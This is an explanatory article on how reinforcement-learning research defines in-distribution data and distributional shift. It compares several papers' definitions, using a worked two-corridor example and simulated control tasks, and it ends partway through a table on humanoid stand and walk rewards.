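# What counts as in-distribution in reinforcement learning: changed rewards, changed dynamics and policies from different training runs

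## What does "the distribution" mean when an agent generates its own data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and industrial controllers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a safeguard developed in other areas of machine learning. An OOD detector compares new data with reference data, which represent the conditions the designers prepared the system for, and flags new data that differ. Data that match the reference are in-distribution.

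"The distribution" is hard to define in reinforcement learning because an agent's data depend partly on the agent. Two agents in the same building, under the same physics, can generate quite different data.

### Data that arrive and data that an agent makes

Image classification is the simpler case because the classifier does not influence which images it sees next. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the training images come from one fixed distribution, a detector scores each new image, and a threshold on the score separates in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. A classic score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class.

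Researchers usually grade detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly drawn OOD sample a higher score than a randomly drawn in-distribution sample, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the detection threshold or on whether the OOD samples do any damage. For classifiers, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) formalizes this last point by showing that the ideal OOD score tracks a ratio of input densities rather than the error that a better model could have avoided.

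Image data also come with labels, which help distinguish kinds of change. A blurred photo of a cat still fits the label "cat", but a photo of a horse fits neither label in a cat-and-dog classifier. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out that reinforcement-learning data have no such labels, and they blame this for the field's loose use of "OOD detection" and "anomaly detection" as interchangeable terms.

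The larger difference is that each action affects the next state, and so everything after it. A warehouse vehicle that turns left will next see the left-hand aisle. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this feedback as the structural difference from finding outliers among independent samples. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors in reinforcement learning, concludes that methods built for images do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning.

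*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, gives bounds that show how large the feedback can be. Suppose an agent learns to copy the correct action in every state of a dataset and has an error rate of ε on similar states. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the agent instead gathers states by following its own policy, and someone supplies the correct actions for them, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and one error per thousand, the two terms are 10 and 0.1. The extra factor of H arises because one mistake can carry the agent into states that the dataset never covered, where its error rate is no longer ε and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

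When an agent generates its own data, it is unclear which data should count as the reference. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), which introduces a general-purpose OOD detector, calls the definition of in-distribution in reinforcement learning "inherently ambiguous". The paper tests its detector on tasks that share their physics but differ in reward, on datasets collected by different policies, and on policies that differ only by random seed. In the last test, a detector succeeds if it tells apart two policies trained with different seeds, but an operator who had only retrained the same agent might call that result a false alarm.

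### Tasks, policies and visit frequencies

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition dynamics P(s'|s,a), the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s
- a reward function
- a starting distribution ρ₀ over first states
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives

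"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. For a warehouse vehicle, the state might be its position and speed, the actions might be steering commands, and the agent might receive a reward for reaching the destination without a collision.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and is usually a neural network. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one run. The return is the sum of a trajectory's rewards, each discounted for its delay. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

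Run one policy in one environment many times and the records settle into stable proportions: so many visits to this state, so many uses of that action there. These proportions form the state-action distribution, also called the occupancy or visitation distribution. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) writes the discounted version as

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The discounted distribution weights the probability that the agent is in state s and chooses action a at step t by γᵗ, then sums over all steps. Multiplying by (1 − γ) makes the entries sum to one, since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Discounting gives early steps more weight. In a small engine-replacement problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best policy's undiscounted shares for the two states are 0.6667 and 0.3333. The discounted shares are 0.6897 and 0.3103 because every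 run starts with a good engine.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives the undiscounted version, which weighs all steps equally, and notes that a policy's performance follows directly from these distributions. In the discounted case, with r(s,a) for the expected reward of a pair, the expected return is

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(s,a) r(s,a)

Someone can therefore replace r, leave every entry of d^π in place, and change the return all the same.

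Most modern agents also store past experience in a replay buffer, which holds transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that the learning algorithm uses repeatedly. Because the policy changes while the buffer fills, the buffer normally contains transitions from many successive policies. Other projects use a fixed dataset, and the policy that collected it is called the behaviour policy.

### Four factors that can change one at a time

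The probability of a trajectory τ is a product. Levine and colleagues write it with three factors: the start, the policy and the dynamics. Treating the reward as a random quantity too adds a fourth:

p(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × R(rₜ|sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)

The agent contributes π and the environment contributes the rest. Dividing the probability of a trajectory under new conditions by its probability under the old ones shows what it means for a factor to change alone. If only the dynamics differ, then ρ₀, π and R appear identically above and below the line and cancel. What remains (wherever the old probability is not zero) is

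p_new(τ) / p_old(τ) = ∏ₜ P_new(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / P_old(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

A change of policy leaves only the ratio of the two policies, and likewise for the start and the reward.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, carried out such isolated changes in a 30 × 30 grid where an agent must reach a target among ten obstacles. Training ran for 400 episodes, and after episode 250 they altered one thing:

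- **Start:** the agent began on the right side of the grid instead of the bottom.
- **Dynamics:** the obstacles, until then fixed, moved one cell per step.
- **Reward:** hitting an obstacle cost 1 instead of 10, reaching the target paid 1 instead of 10, and each move cost 0.1 instead of 0.0001.
- **Policy:** the software rounded the numbers from which the agent picks its action.

They treat perception as a further factor, p(o|s), for agents that receive a sensor reading o instead of the state s. In the grid, they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction.

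The states an agent visits later in an episode result from the starting state, the policy and the dynamics over the earlier steps, so they are not a separate factor. A change in any of these three can shift the state-action distribution, but only if it affects situations that arise. For example, blocking an aisle that the vehicle never uses leaves its records unchanged.

The factors are also independent only while the policy π stays fixed. Training fits π to the reward and the dynamics, so retraining on a new reward will often change π too, and the records will then reflect both changes.

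Identifying which factor a known hazard changes is fairly easy. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, by Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, does this for a warehouse vehicle, with hazards such as a changed layout, noisy sensors and an unusual starting position, and traces each hazard to one or at most two components of the MDP. Identifying the changed factor from the records is much harder. Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which an agent begins in the left of two positions in 70% of episodes, and an accurate camera reports which one it is in. Then the share of left-hand starts drops to 30% and somebody mirrors the camera. The camera still reads "left" 70% of the time, although two factors have changed. The change can be detected from the readings only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

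### Training seeds and level seeds

A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random number generator. Reinforcement learning uses seeds for several purposes, and a seed's purpose determines which factors it affects.

A training seed fixes the randomness of one training run. According to Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that randomness includes the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions, and the order in which the algorithm samples stored transitions. Graphics processors and the environment add further randomness. Nagarajan et al. describe how a small early difference between two agents' experience changes what each one learns, and therefore what each one experiences next. Once training is over, the only factor that differs between the two runs is the policy, π.

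The difference can be easy to see. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some of the robot policies trained to insert a peg learned to reorient it by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on hardware. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that runs with similar final returns can still behave differently and fail in different ways.

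A level seed selects the task. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, it completely determines the level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol of training on 200 fixed levels and testing on the full range. The survey treats the seed as a "context" that can set everything except the set of actions, including the starting distribution, the dynamics, the reward and the observations. So "we tested on unseen seeds" may mean testing an old policy in a new environment or a new policy in an old environment.

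Simulators use seeds for a third purpose, to determine which outcome occurs when the dynamics are random. Once the policy is trained, changing that seed leaves all the factors the same, so it only draws another sample from the same distribution.

### Two corridors

A task small enough to solve by hand shows how much the data and their causes can vary independently. An agent starts in state S. The action Up leads to U, the entrance to an upper corridor, and Down leads to D, the entrance to a lower one. From either state, the only action is Forward, which ends the episode with reward 1. The first move earns nothing and there is no discounting, so the return is 1 either way.

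Suppose we train the agent twice with different training seeds. Nothing in the task favours either corridor, and run A ends up always going Up while run B ends up always going Down. Each episode has two steps, so run A's data are half (S, Up) and half (U, Forward), while run B's are half (S, Down) and half (D, Forward).

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Some papers leave out the halving, as *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) does when it compares the states that two policies visit. Runs A and B share no state-action pair, so the distance between them is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, even though the two agents are equally good.

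Next, we keep run A's policy but change the dynamics by making the floor slippery, so that the first move lands in the other corridor with probability 0.2. The share of (S, Up) stays at 0.5, (U, Forward) falls to 0.4, and (D, Forward) rises from 0 to 0.1. The distance from run A's original data is ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The return is still 1, since both corridors give a reward of 1.

Now suppose the floor is dry, the agent uses run A's policy again, and the reward for Forward from U is 0. The agent behaves as it did originally, so the distance is 0, but its return falls from 1 to 0.

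Finally, retrain on the new reward. The agent learns to go Down, like run B, and earns 1.

| Case | Dynamics | Reward | State-action distribution (distance from run A) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | original | original | 0 | 1 |
| Run B, another training seed | original | original | 1 | 1 |
| Run A's policy, slippery floor | changed | original | 0.1 | 1 |
| Run A's policy, upper corridor pays 0 | original | changed | 0 | 0 |
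| Agent retrained on the new reward | original | changed | 1 | 1 |

We cannot tell from the size of a change in the data what caused it or how much harm it did. In the table, the case with the largest distance has no loss, and the only case with a total loss has a distance of zero.

Without the reward column, the retrained agent's data look like the result of a change of seed. In this example, including the column would not help, because the retrained agent's finished policy never enters the upper corridor and so never records the changed reward. Its data match run B's in every field, so no detector could separate the two from those records. The changed reward would appear in the replay buffer, in records of exploratory visits to U during training.

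If the reward stays the same, distance limits harm, because the return cannot change by more than the number of steps times the range of the rewards times the distance. Suppose the lower corridor had always ended in a pit with reward −100. Run A, which never goes there, would still earn 1 on a dry floor. On the slippery floor the distance would again be 0.1, but the return would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. The return would fall by 20.2, which is exactly the limit, 2 × 101 × 0.1. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if we know that the reward has not changed and that no very bad outcome is within reach. A large distance may cause no harm, as in run B.

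These distances also depend on what each sample includes. If it includes the next state, the slippery floor moves the data by 0.2 instead of 0.1, because the transition from (S, Up) to D is itself new. If it includes the reward, the unpaid corridor moves the data by 0.5 instead of 0. Discounting also changes the distances. If γ = 0.9 and the agent stays in a resting state forever after the episode ends, runs A and B are only 0.19 apart, because both spend most of their discounted time in that state.

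A crude detector that flags any state-action pair absent from run A's data gets an AUROC of 1.0 on run B. On the slippery floor, it flags one sample in ten and the rest tie with run A's samples, so its AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. On the corridor with its reward removed, it gets 0.5, which is no better than guessing, even though this is the only case where the agent has stopped earning reward.

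Larger experiments also show that the size of a change only loosely predicts how much it lowers performance. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results for a policy trained without noise on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the policy's return from 5,751 to 901 when added to its observations, but only to 3,790 when added to its actions. They caution that equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong disturbances. Their own grid experiments avoid this problem by applying the same change to several learning algorithms. When the obstacles began to move, the algorithm DQN returned close to its earlier success rate. For PPO, another standard algorithm, moving obstacles did more damage than any other change they tried.

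## Which definitions of in-distribution are in use, and what does each count as a shift?

Researchers have published at least seven definitions of "out-of-distribution" for reinforcement learning, and the definitions conflict on most of the cases in the two-corridor example. This is partly because some definitions apply the term to an environment, and others to a single transition, a state-action pair or a whole dataset.

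*OOD-RL-Bench* defines a shift broadly, as a divergence from the training distribution in states, transitions, observations, rewards or trajectories. Its tests are narrower, with categories for observation, temporal, distributional, action and dynamics anomalies but none for rewards. Its in-distribution data are runs of one trained policy in an unaltered environment.

### Only the environment can shift

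Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, define their problem as detecting when the dynamics of a temporal process change from the training dynamics. They train one good policy for each of seven simulated tasks and, as a reference, record 10,000 trajectories of observations per task in the unaltered simulator. They then alter the simulator at a random moment in a run and record what follows. Four of their alterations change the physics or the machine: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and different parts, such as a weaker motor. The other four corrupt the sensors, which doesn't change the physics, but Danesh and Fern point out that a policy reacting to false readings can change the rest of the trajectory.

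Danesh and Fern compare trajectories because, if the new ones match the reference, performance should match too. This follows only if the reward function stays the same. When the upper corridor stops giving a reward, run A's observation trajectories still match the reference exactly, but its return is zero. So the definition suits a machine whose goal is fixed but whose environment may change. Within those limits, it picks out changes that affect performance. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the policy's average reward fell from 213.5 to between 81.0 and 185.8 under the eight alterations. Danesh and Fern left out alterations that would make the policy crash at once, since a crash is trivial to detect.

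Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, give a more formal definition. They begin from the missing labels. Many policies can be equally good in the same state, so there is no single correct answer from which to build an in-distribution class. They compare whole tasks instead. Let M_A be the training MDP, and let Γ be an operation that turns one MDP into another by altering some aspect of it. Then:

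- samples from M_A are in-distribution
- samples from Γ(M_A) are OOD

Although "any aspect" would include the reward, Haider and colleagues also require Γ to be a "semantic" perturbation, which they argue should effectively shift the transition function. Observation noise does not qualify because it hides the state without changing how the state evolves.

They also split perturbations by strength. After a minor perturbation, where Γ(M_A) ≈ M_A, the policy should perform normally and the detector should raise no alarm. After a severe one, the policy should perform worse and the detector should raise an alarm. They acknowledge that this split may oversimplify, and the corridors illustrate the problem. The slippery floor changes the dynamics without hurting the agent's performance, while the same small slip above a pit is disastrous.

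This definition also doesn't match how Haider and colleagues build their reference. An MDP produces no samples until some policy acts in it. Read literally, the definition makes every transition that any policy could generate in M_A in-distribution, including all of run B's. But they collect their reference by following one policy. A detector fitted to run A has no examples from the lower corridor and may well flag run B there, which would be a false alarm under their definition.

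Nasvytis and colleagues bring observation faults back in by naming two kinds of anomaly:

- A **sensory anomaly** changes the observations that the agent receives and leaves the dynamics unchanged.
- A **semantic anomaly** changes the transition function P(S'|S,A).

"Generalized OOD detection" is their term for detecting either. Two of their benchmarks use the same kind of noise, which shows how similar the two can be. In one, the noise distorts what the agent sees after the simulator has computed the next state, as dust on a camera lens would. In the other, the noise alters the state before the simulator computes the next one, so the physics becomes erratic.

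Nasvytis and colleagues adapt this vocabulary from supervised learning, where a semantic shift is a change in the labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so they use the dynamics instead. This choice is questionable because a label is the right answer for an input, and the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the best action, which depends on the reward as much as on the dynamics. Under their definition, the slippery floor is a semantic anomaly even though going Up is still as good as any other choice. Removing the reward from the upper corridor makes Up the wrong choice, but this change fits neither of their categories.

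### Unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment

Nasvytis and colleagues describe OOD detection as identifying situations that the agent did not encounter in its training environments. An aisle that a warehouse vehicle never visited during training fits this description, but it is neither a sensory nor a semantic anomaly, because nothing in the warehouse has changed.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) execution to include both state-based and environment-based cases. State-based OOD execution occurs when the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training, or one where outcomes are so random that its choice of action makes little difference. Environment-based OOD execution occurs when the states and actions are familiar from training but the environment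 responds differently. They argue that earlier methods based on the dynamics miss unfamiliar states, while those based on the agent's uncertainty miss altered environments.

Their informal account of the environment-based case allows both the transition function and the reward function to differ between training and deployment. Their formal account assumes that each state has the same reward in both, so an action's expected reward can change only if the action leads somewhere else. If the only change is that a corridor stops giving reward, the informal account counts it as OOD, but the formal account's assumption rules it out.

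The formal account compares T_t, the transition probabilities as the learner experienced them in training, with T_d, the probabilities in deployment. Π is the learned policy and δ is a tolerance. The first condition for a transition from s₁ to s₂ to be OOD is

P( T_t(s₂|s₁,Π(s₁)) ≠ T_d(s₂|s₁,Π(s₁)) ) > δ

The condition covers only the action that the policy would choose, so a change that affects only other actions does not count as a shift. Because T_t comes from experience, a state with little training data can meet the condition even if the environment has not changed.

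Prashant and colleagues consider this insufficient, because a state with very random outcomes would still pass as in-distribution. Their second condition compares the state that actually follows with the one that training would lead us to expect:

P( E_{T_t(s|s₁,Π(s₁))}[s] ≠ s₂ ) > δ

Where the states are separate categories, the most frequent next state takes the place of the expected value. (With continuous states, exact equality almost never holds, so their working detector relies on a threshold for the error instead.)

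The two conditions can conflict. Suppose training and deployment are identical, with a corridor floor so slippery that the first move lands in either corridor with probability ½. Given enough training, T_t and T_d agree, so the move is not OOD under the first condition. But the next state differs from whichever one we call most frequent half the time, so the move is OOD under the second condition for any δ below 0.5. Data from the training distribution can therefore count as OOD under the second condition, which makes sense as a warning that the outcome is unpredictable but not as a test for a change of distribution.

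The earlier warehouse analysis by Haider and colleagues places states that the agent could explore during training in a "novelty region" and reserves "OOD region" for samples from a different distribution. Haider and colleagues would therefore call the unvisited aisle novel, while Prashant and colleagues would call it OOD.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* defines a condition as OOD when any component of the agent-environment loop diverges from the training setup while the deployed policy stays fixed. It nevertheless tests a score for unfamiliar state-action pairs, because a disturbance can push an agent into unfamiliar states where each individual transition remains predictable. Adding that score to the main detector brought no discernible benefit. But the tests used injected faults, so they provide little evidence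 about unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment.

### What the agent has trained on

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the agent's own training experience to define what is in-distribution. They rely on the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Their example is the distance that cars cover on a highway in a given time. If nobody records speed, the distances look random however many cars pass, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the records include speed but every car so far drove equally fast, the uncertainty about other speeds is epistemic, because observing cars at those speeds would remove it.

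They define the in-distribution set 𝕀 as all state-action pairs that the agent used in training. Every other pair belongs to the OOD set 𝕆. With U_Q for the epistemic uncertainty in the agent's estimate of the return from a pair, they expect

U_Q(𝕆) > U_Q(𝕀)

because training reduces the uncertainty only for pairs in 𝕀. The supporting result is that epistemic uncertainty is approximately inversely proportional to the density of the input data, which earlier work showed for generalized linear regression and multilayer neural networks. They set the threshold at the average uncertainty over 𝕀 plus one standard deviation.

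Strictly, a pair is OOD if it was absent from training, and uncertainty is a way to guess whether it was. One visit puts a pair in 𝕀 but may hardly reduce the uncertainty about it, so uncertainty can be high even for an in-distribution pair. The results also depend on how uncertainty is estimated. Sedlmeier and colleagues got reliable results from ensembles of networks, but another method, concrete dropout, did not produce higher uncertainty in OOD situations.

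This reference is much wider than the data from a finished policy, because it includes exploration. If run A tried Down and then Forward even once during training, both of run B's state-action pairs are already in run A's 𝕀, so nothing that run B does is OOD for agent A, even though the total variation distance between the two finished policies is 1. Removing a reward doesn't count as a shift either, since the state-action pair stays the same. A change in dynamics counts only if it leads to pairs that the agent never trained on, so a fault that sends every Up move into the lower corridor doesn't count if the agent has been there before. The experiments don't quite match this definition, because Sedlmeier and colleagues produce their OOD samples by modifying the environment after training.

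### The mechanism that produces the data

Wibowo and colleagues define a shift by its cause. They split one step of interaction into five components, namely the four factors of a trajectory and the observation mechanism p(o|s), each with its own generating function:

p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s'|s,a) p(r|s,a,s')

Here p(s) is a separate factor only at the start of an episode. A distributional shift is a difference between this joint distribution before and after some point, for given policy parameters θ:

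p_pre(s,o,a,s',r) ≠ p_post(s,o,a,s',r)

Given θ, such a difference can occur only if at least one generating function changes. For example, obstacles that always move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new observations without causing a shift. Replacing that rule with random moves is a shift in the dynamics.

Wibowo and colleagues call the third component, p(a|s,o), the policy implementation. They count a shift here when there is a change in how the system turns θ into actions, for example lower numerical precision, pruning (removing parts of a network) or different hardware. They do not count changes to θ from learning as a shift.

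One definition of "OOD" depends on when the environment changes. If the floor becomes slippery between training and evaluation, the setting is OOD. If the same change in dynamics happens while the agent is still learning, it is called non-stationarity instead.

The best argument for this scheme is that it limits what a robustness claim can mean. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse published results for PIE-G, a method for learning from images, on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Its success rate fell from about 86% in training to 60% under the harder change of colours and textures, and to 16% under the harder change of camera view. It would be fair to call PIE-G "robust to distributional shift" based on the colour and texture result, but not the camera result.

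The boundaries between components depend on modelling choices. Wibowo and colleagues treat a new background colour as a change in the starting state, moving lights as a change in the dynamics and a moved camera as a change in the observation mechanism. Under the definitions of Nasvytis and colleagues, a new background colour that leaves the physics alone looks like a sensory anomaly. Wibowo and colleagues count motor noise as a change in dynamics because they define a as the action before the noise is added. If a were the executed action, the same noise would belong to the policy implementation.

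### The dataset as the reference

Barkley and colleagues need no account of mechanisms. They start from a probability density p and its entropy H(p), which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. A set of n points is δ-typical if

H(p) − δ ≤ −(1/n) log p(x₁,…,xₙ) ≤ H(p) + δ

and δ-OOD otherwise. In practice they judge one point at a time, so n = 1.

The inequality has two sides, so a point can also be OOD because its density is too high. In a standard bell curve in 100 dimensions, almost all samples lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but practically no sample lands near it. Its −log p is 50 below the entropy (in natural logarithms). A detector that flags only low-density points would miss the centre.

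Nothing in the formula refers to a task, a policy or physics, so p can be any distribution the user chooses. In the experiments, each data point consists of an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward. Data count as OOD if the reward, the behaviour policy or the training seed behind them differs. The stated reason is that policies for the same task can differ markedly in the states they visit and the actions they take. This definition is useful to someone curating a collection of datasets, for example, who may want to know where each record came from, whether or not the physics was the same.

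The formula and the experimental labels define in-distribution slightly differently. The formula classifies each point, whereas the labels depend on the source, so every transition from the second buffer is OOD, even one that also appears in the first. If a run C went Up in half its episodes and Down in the other half, half of its transitions would be identical to run A's. With run A as the reference and a detector that scores single transitions, the best possible AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because the detector couldn't distinguish the shared half from run A's transitions.

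Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, also uses the dataset as the reference, but the criterion is whether the dataset covers what the policy does. Wibowo and colleagues describe the concern as a learned policy that selects actions in regions where the dataset has little data, with the environment unchanged. Coverage is asymmetric. A dataset from run C covers everything that run A's policy does, but a dataset from run A does not cover run C's policy because it contains nothing about the lower corridor. The total variation distance between the two runs is 0.5 in either direction, so it does not capture this asymmetry.

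### Five cases

The table below applies each definition to five cases. The reward and dynamics columns assume a fixed policy, and the seed and buffer columns assume an unchanged task. "Silent" means that neither the definition nor the way the paper labels its data is enough to decide the case. Where a paper does not discuss a case but its definition is enough to decide it, the entry follows the definition.

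| Definition | Reward change | Dynamics change | New training seed | Different buffer, same task | Rare state, same environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Silent | Yes | Silent | Silent | No |
| Haider and colleagues | No, once narrowed to dynamics | Yes, if severe | No | No | No |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Silent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prashant and colleagues | Informally yes, formally excluded | Yes, for actions the policy takes | Only where training was thin | Only where training was thin | Yes, if training was thin |
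| Sedlmeier and colleagues | No | Only through untrained pairs | Only through untrained pairs | Only through untrained pairs | Only if training never used it |
| Wibowo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Barkley and colleagues | Yes | Yes by the formula | Yes | Yes | Yes by the formula |
| Offline coverage | No | Only through uncovered pairs | Only through uncovered pairs | Only through uncovered pairs | Yes, if the dataset is thin there |

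The definitions agree most on changed dynamics, which none of them excludes outright as a shift. For changed rewards, only two rows have an unqualified yes, for different reasons. Wibowo and colleagues count the change because the reward mechanism is different, as long as the agent enters situations where that matters. Barkley and colleagues count it only because the reward is one of the recorded numbers.

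The definitions disagree most in the seed column. Wibowo and colleagues do not discuss seeds by name, but under their rule two runs of one algorithm on one task involve no shift, because they differ only in θ. Barkley and colleagues use the same difference to test detectors and expect a good one to flag it.

### Is a learning update a shift?

Wibowo and colleagues apply their rule consistently, saying that the coverage gap in offline learning is not a component-level source of shift either. They leave its place in the scheme to future work. Other authors use "shift" differently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) coins the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a shift "caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour". Its example is a content recommender whose output changes the mix of users it later serves.

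An obvious objection to Wibowo and colleagues' definition is that a detector receives only data, not the mechanism that produced it. Suppose that in the corridors, run A's network scores Up at 1.0004 and Down at 1.0001, and the agent picks the higher score. An engineer moves the network to a cheaper chip that rounds to two decimals. The scores now tie, the software breaks ties in favour of Down, and the agent always goes Down. This counts as a policy-implementation shift. Now suppose the engineer instead keeps the old chip and trains the agent a little longer, until Down scores slightly higher. The agent again always goes Down, but this counts as a learning update, not a shift. The two sets of records are identical in every field, so no detector could distinguish the two cases using the records alone.

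The objection is correct, but it would defeat the taxonomy only if Wibowo and colleagues had offered it as a detector. They offer it for experiments in which the experimenter knows what changed, and they call identifying an unknown source an open problem. They ask which part of the system somebody altered, and therefore what a robustness result covers, whereas Barkley and colleagues ask whether one set of records looks like another. Answering one question does not answer the other, since a known change may not affect the records, and it isn't possible to tell from changed records what caused the change.

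Each definition misleads when someone uses it for the other's purpose. A researcher who groups seed differences with changes in physics will overstate how robust a method has been shown to be. An operator who retrains an agent and concludes that there was no shift may overlook that a dynamics model fitted to the old policy's data was not trained on the states the new policy visits. Prashant and colleagues, or anyone working on offline coverage, would want a warning in that case, even though the environment's mechanisms are unchanged.

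The definitions conflict much less when the policy is fixed. With θ constant, any difference in the joint distribution must come from one of the five generating functions, so a lasting difference between two large, fully recorded datasets is also a shift under Wibowo and colleagues' definition. *OOD-RL-Bench* and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* both hold the policy fixed, so the conflict doesn't affect their results, but it returns once an operator retrains the agent.

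## What changes when two tasks share dynamics but have different rewards?

Without retraining, the agent behaves as before, so a new reward changes only the recorded rewards. Retraining may also change the agent's behaviour.

### Frozen and retrained policies

The reward is not one of a policy's inputs. Suppose the reward function changes from r to r′ while the policy π is frozen, meaning that nobody updates it. Then d^π stays the same and the return changes by

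J′(π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d^π(s,a) [r′(s,a) − r(s,a)]

Only the pairs that the policy visits contribute to this sum, so the rewards for all other pairs could change completely without affecting the return or the records.

If the records include rewards, a detector can check whether the rewards have changed. But when each state-action pair has a fixed reward, the total variation distance between the old and new records is the share of visits on which the reward changed, however large or small the change. Adding 0.001 to every reward gives the maximum distance of 1. Cutting one reward from 1 to −1,000, on a pair that makes up a thousandth of all visits, gives a distance of 0.001, even though the average reward per step falls by about 1.

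Many deployed agents receive no reward. During training, a simulator can calculate the reward from quantities that a real robot may be unable to measure, and a trained policy doesn't need the reward to act. A common test of generalisation also runs the trained agent on new tasks without further learning, which Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer. If the records contain only states, actions and next states, changing the reward under a frozen policy doesn't affect them, so no detector can do better than an AUROC of 0.5.

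For example, a warehouse's neighbours might complain about noise, so quiet driving at night now matters more than speed. The vehicle drives exactly as it did before, so a monitor would need another measurement, such as a microphone reading, to notice the problem.

Retraining on r′ produces a new policy π′, and the change in return then has two parts:

J′(π′) − J(π) = [J′(π) − J(π)] + [J′(π′) − J′(π)]

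The first bracket is the change for the frozen policy. The second is what the agent gains by adapting, and only this part involves new behaviour. Once the agent adapts, a detector may find a difference in the states and actions, but a new training seed could have produced the same difference, as in the two-corridor example.

### Three pairs of simulated tasks

The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, has several pairs of tasks with the same body and physics but different rewards. Barkley and colleagues give two of these pairs as examples of identical dynamics: reacher easy and hard, and humanoid stand and walk. In reacher, an arm with two links must bring its tip to a target, which is smaller in the hard version. Any position inside the small target is also inside a large target with the same centre. A policy trained on the small target therefore loses no reward on the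 large one, but a policy trained on the large target may stop outside the small one.

The finger-turn tasks also differ in target size. A jointed finger turns a spinner until the spinner's tip is inside a target, and the hard version again has the smaller one. But here the target size affects the agent's observations as well as the reward. MotrixLab's *Finger Manipulation*, which documents a version of these tasks modelled on the suite, lists the distance from the tip to the target's surface among the observations. If the tip is 10 cm from the target's centre, the observed distance is 4 cm for a target with a radius of 6 cm and 8 cm for one with a radius of 2 cm. A frozen policy may therefore act differently in the same physical position, and a detector could notice the change without seeing any rewards.

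The humanoid pair is cleaner. According to a copy of the suite's source code on Hugging Face, both tasks use the same body, starting positions and observations, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. Both rewards are products of four factors:

- stand: control × standing × upright × still
- walk: control × standing × upright × (5 × move + 1)/6

The control factor is higher for gentler motor commands and never falls below 0.8. "Standing" is 1 if the head is at least 1.4 m above the floor, and "upright" is 1 if the torso is nearly vertical. The tasks differ only in the last factor, which depends on horizontal speed. "Still" is 1 at a standstill and falls smoothly as speed rises. "Move" rises from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 1 m/s and stays at 1 above that.

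| Horizontal speed | Last factor in stand | Last factor in walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 m/s | about 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 1 m/s | 0.75 to 0.78, depending on direction | 1 |

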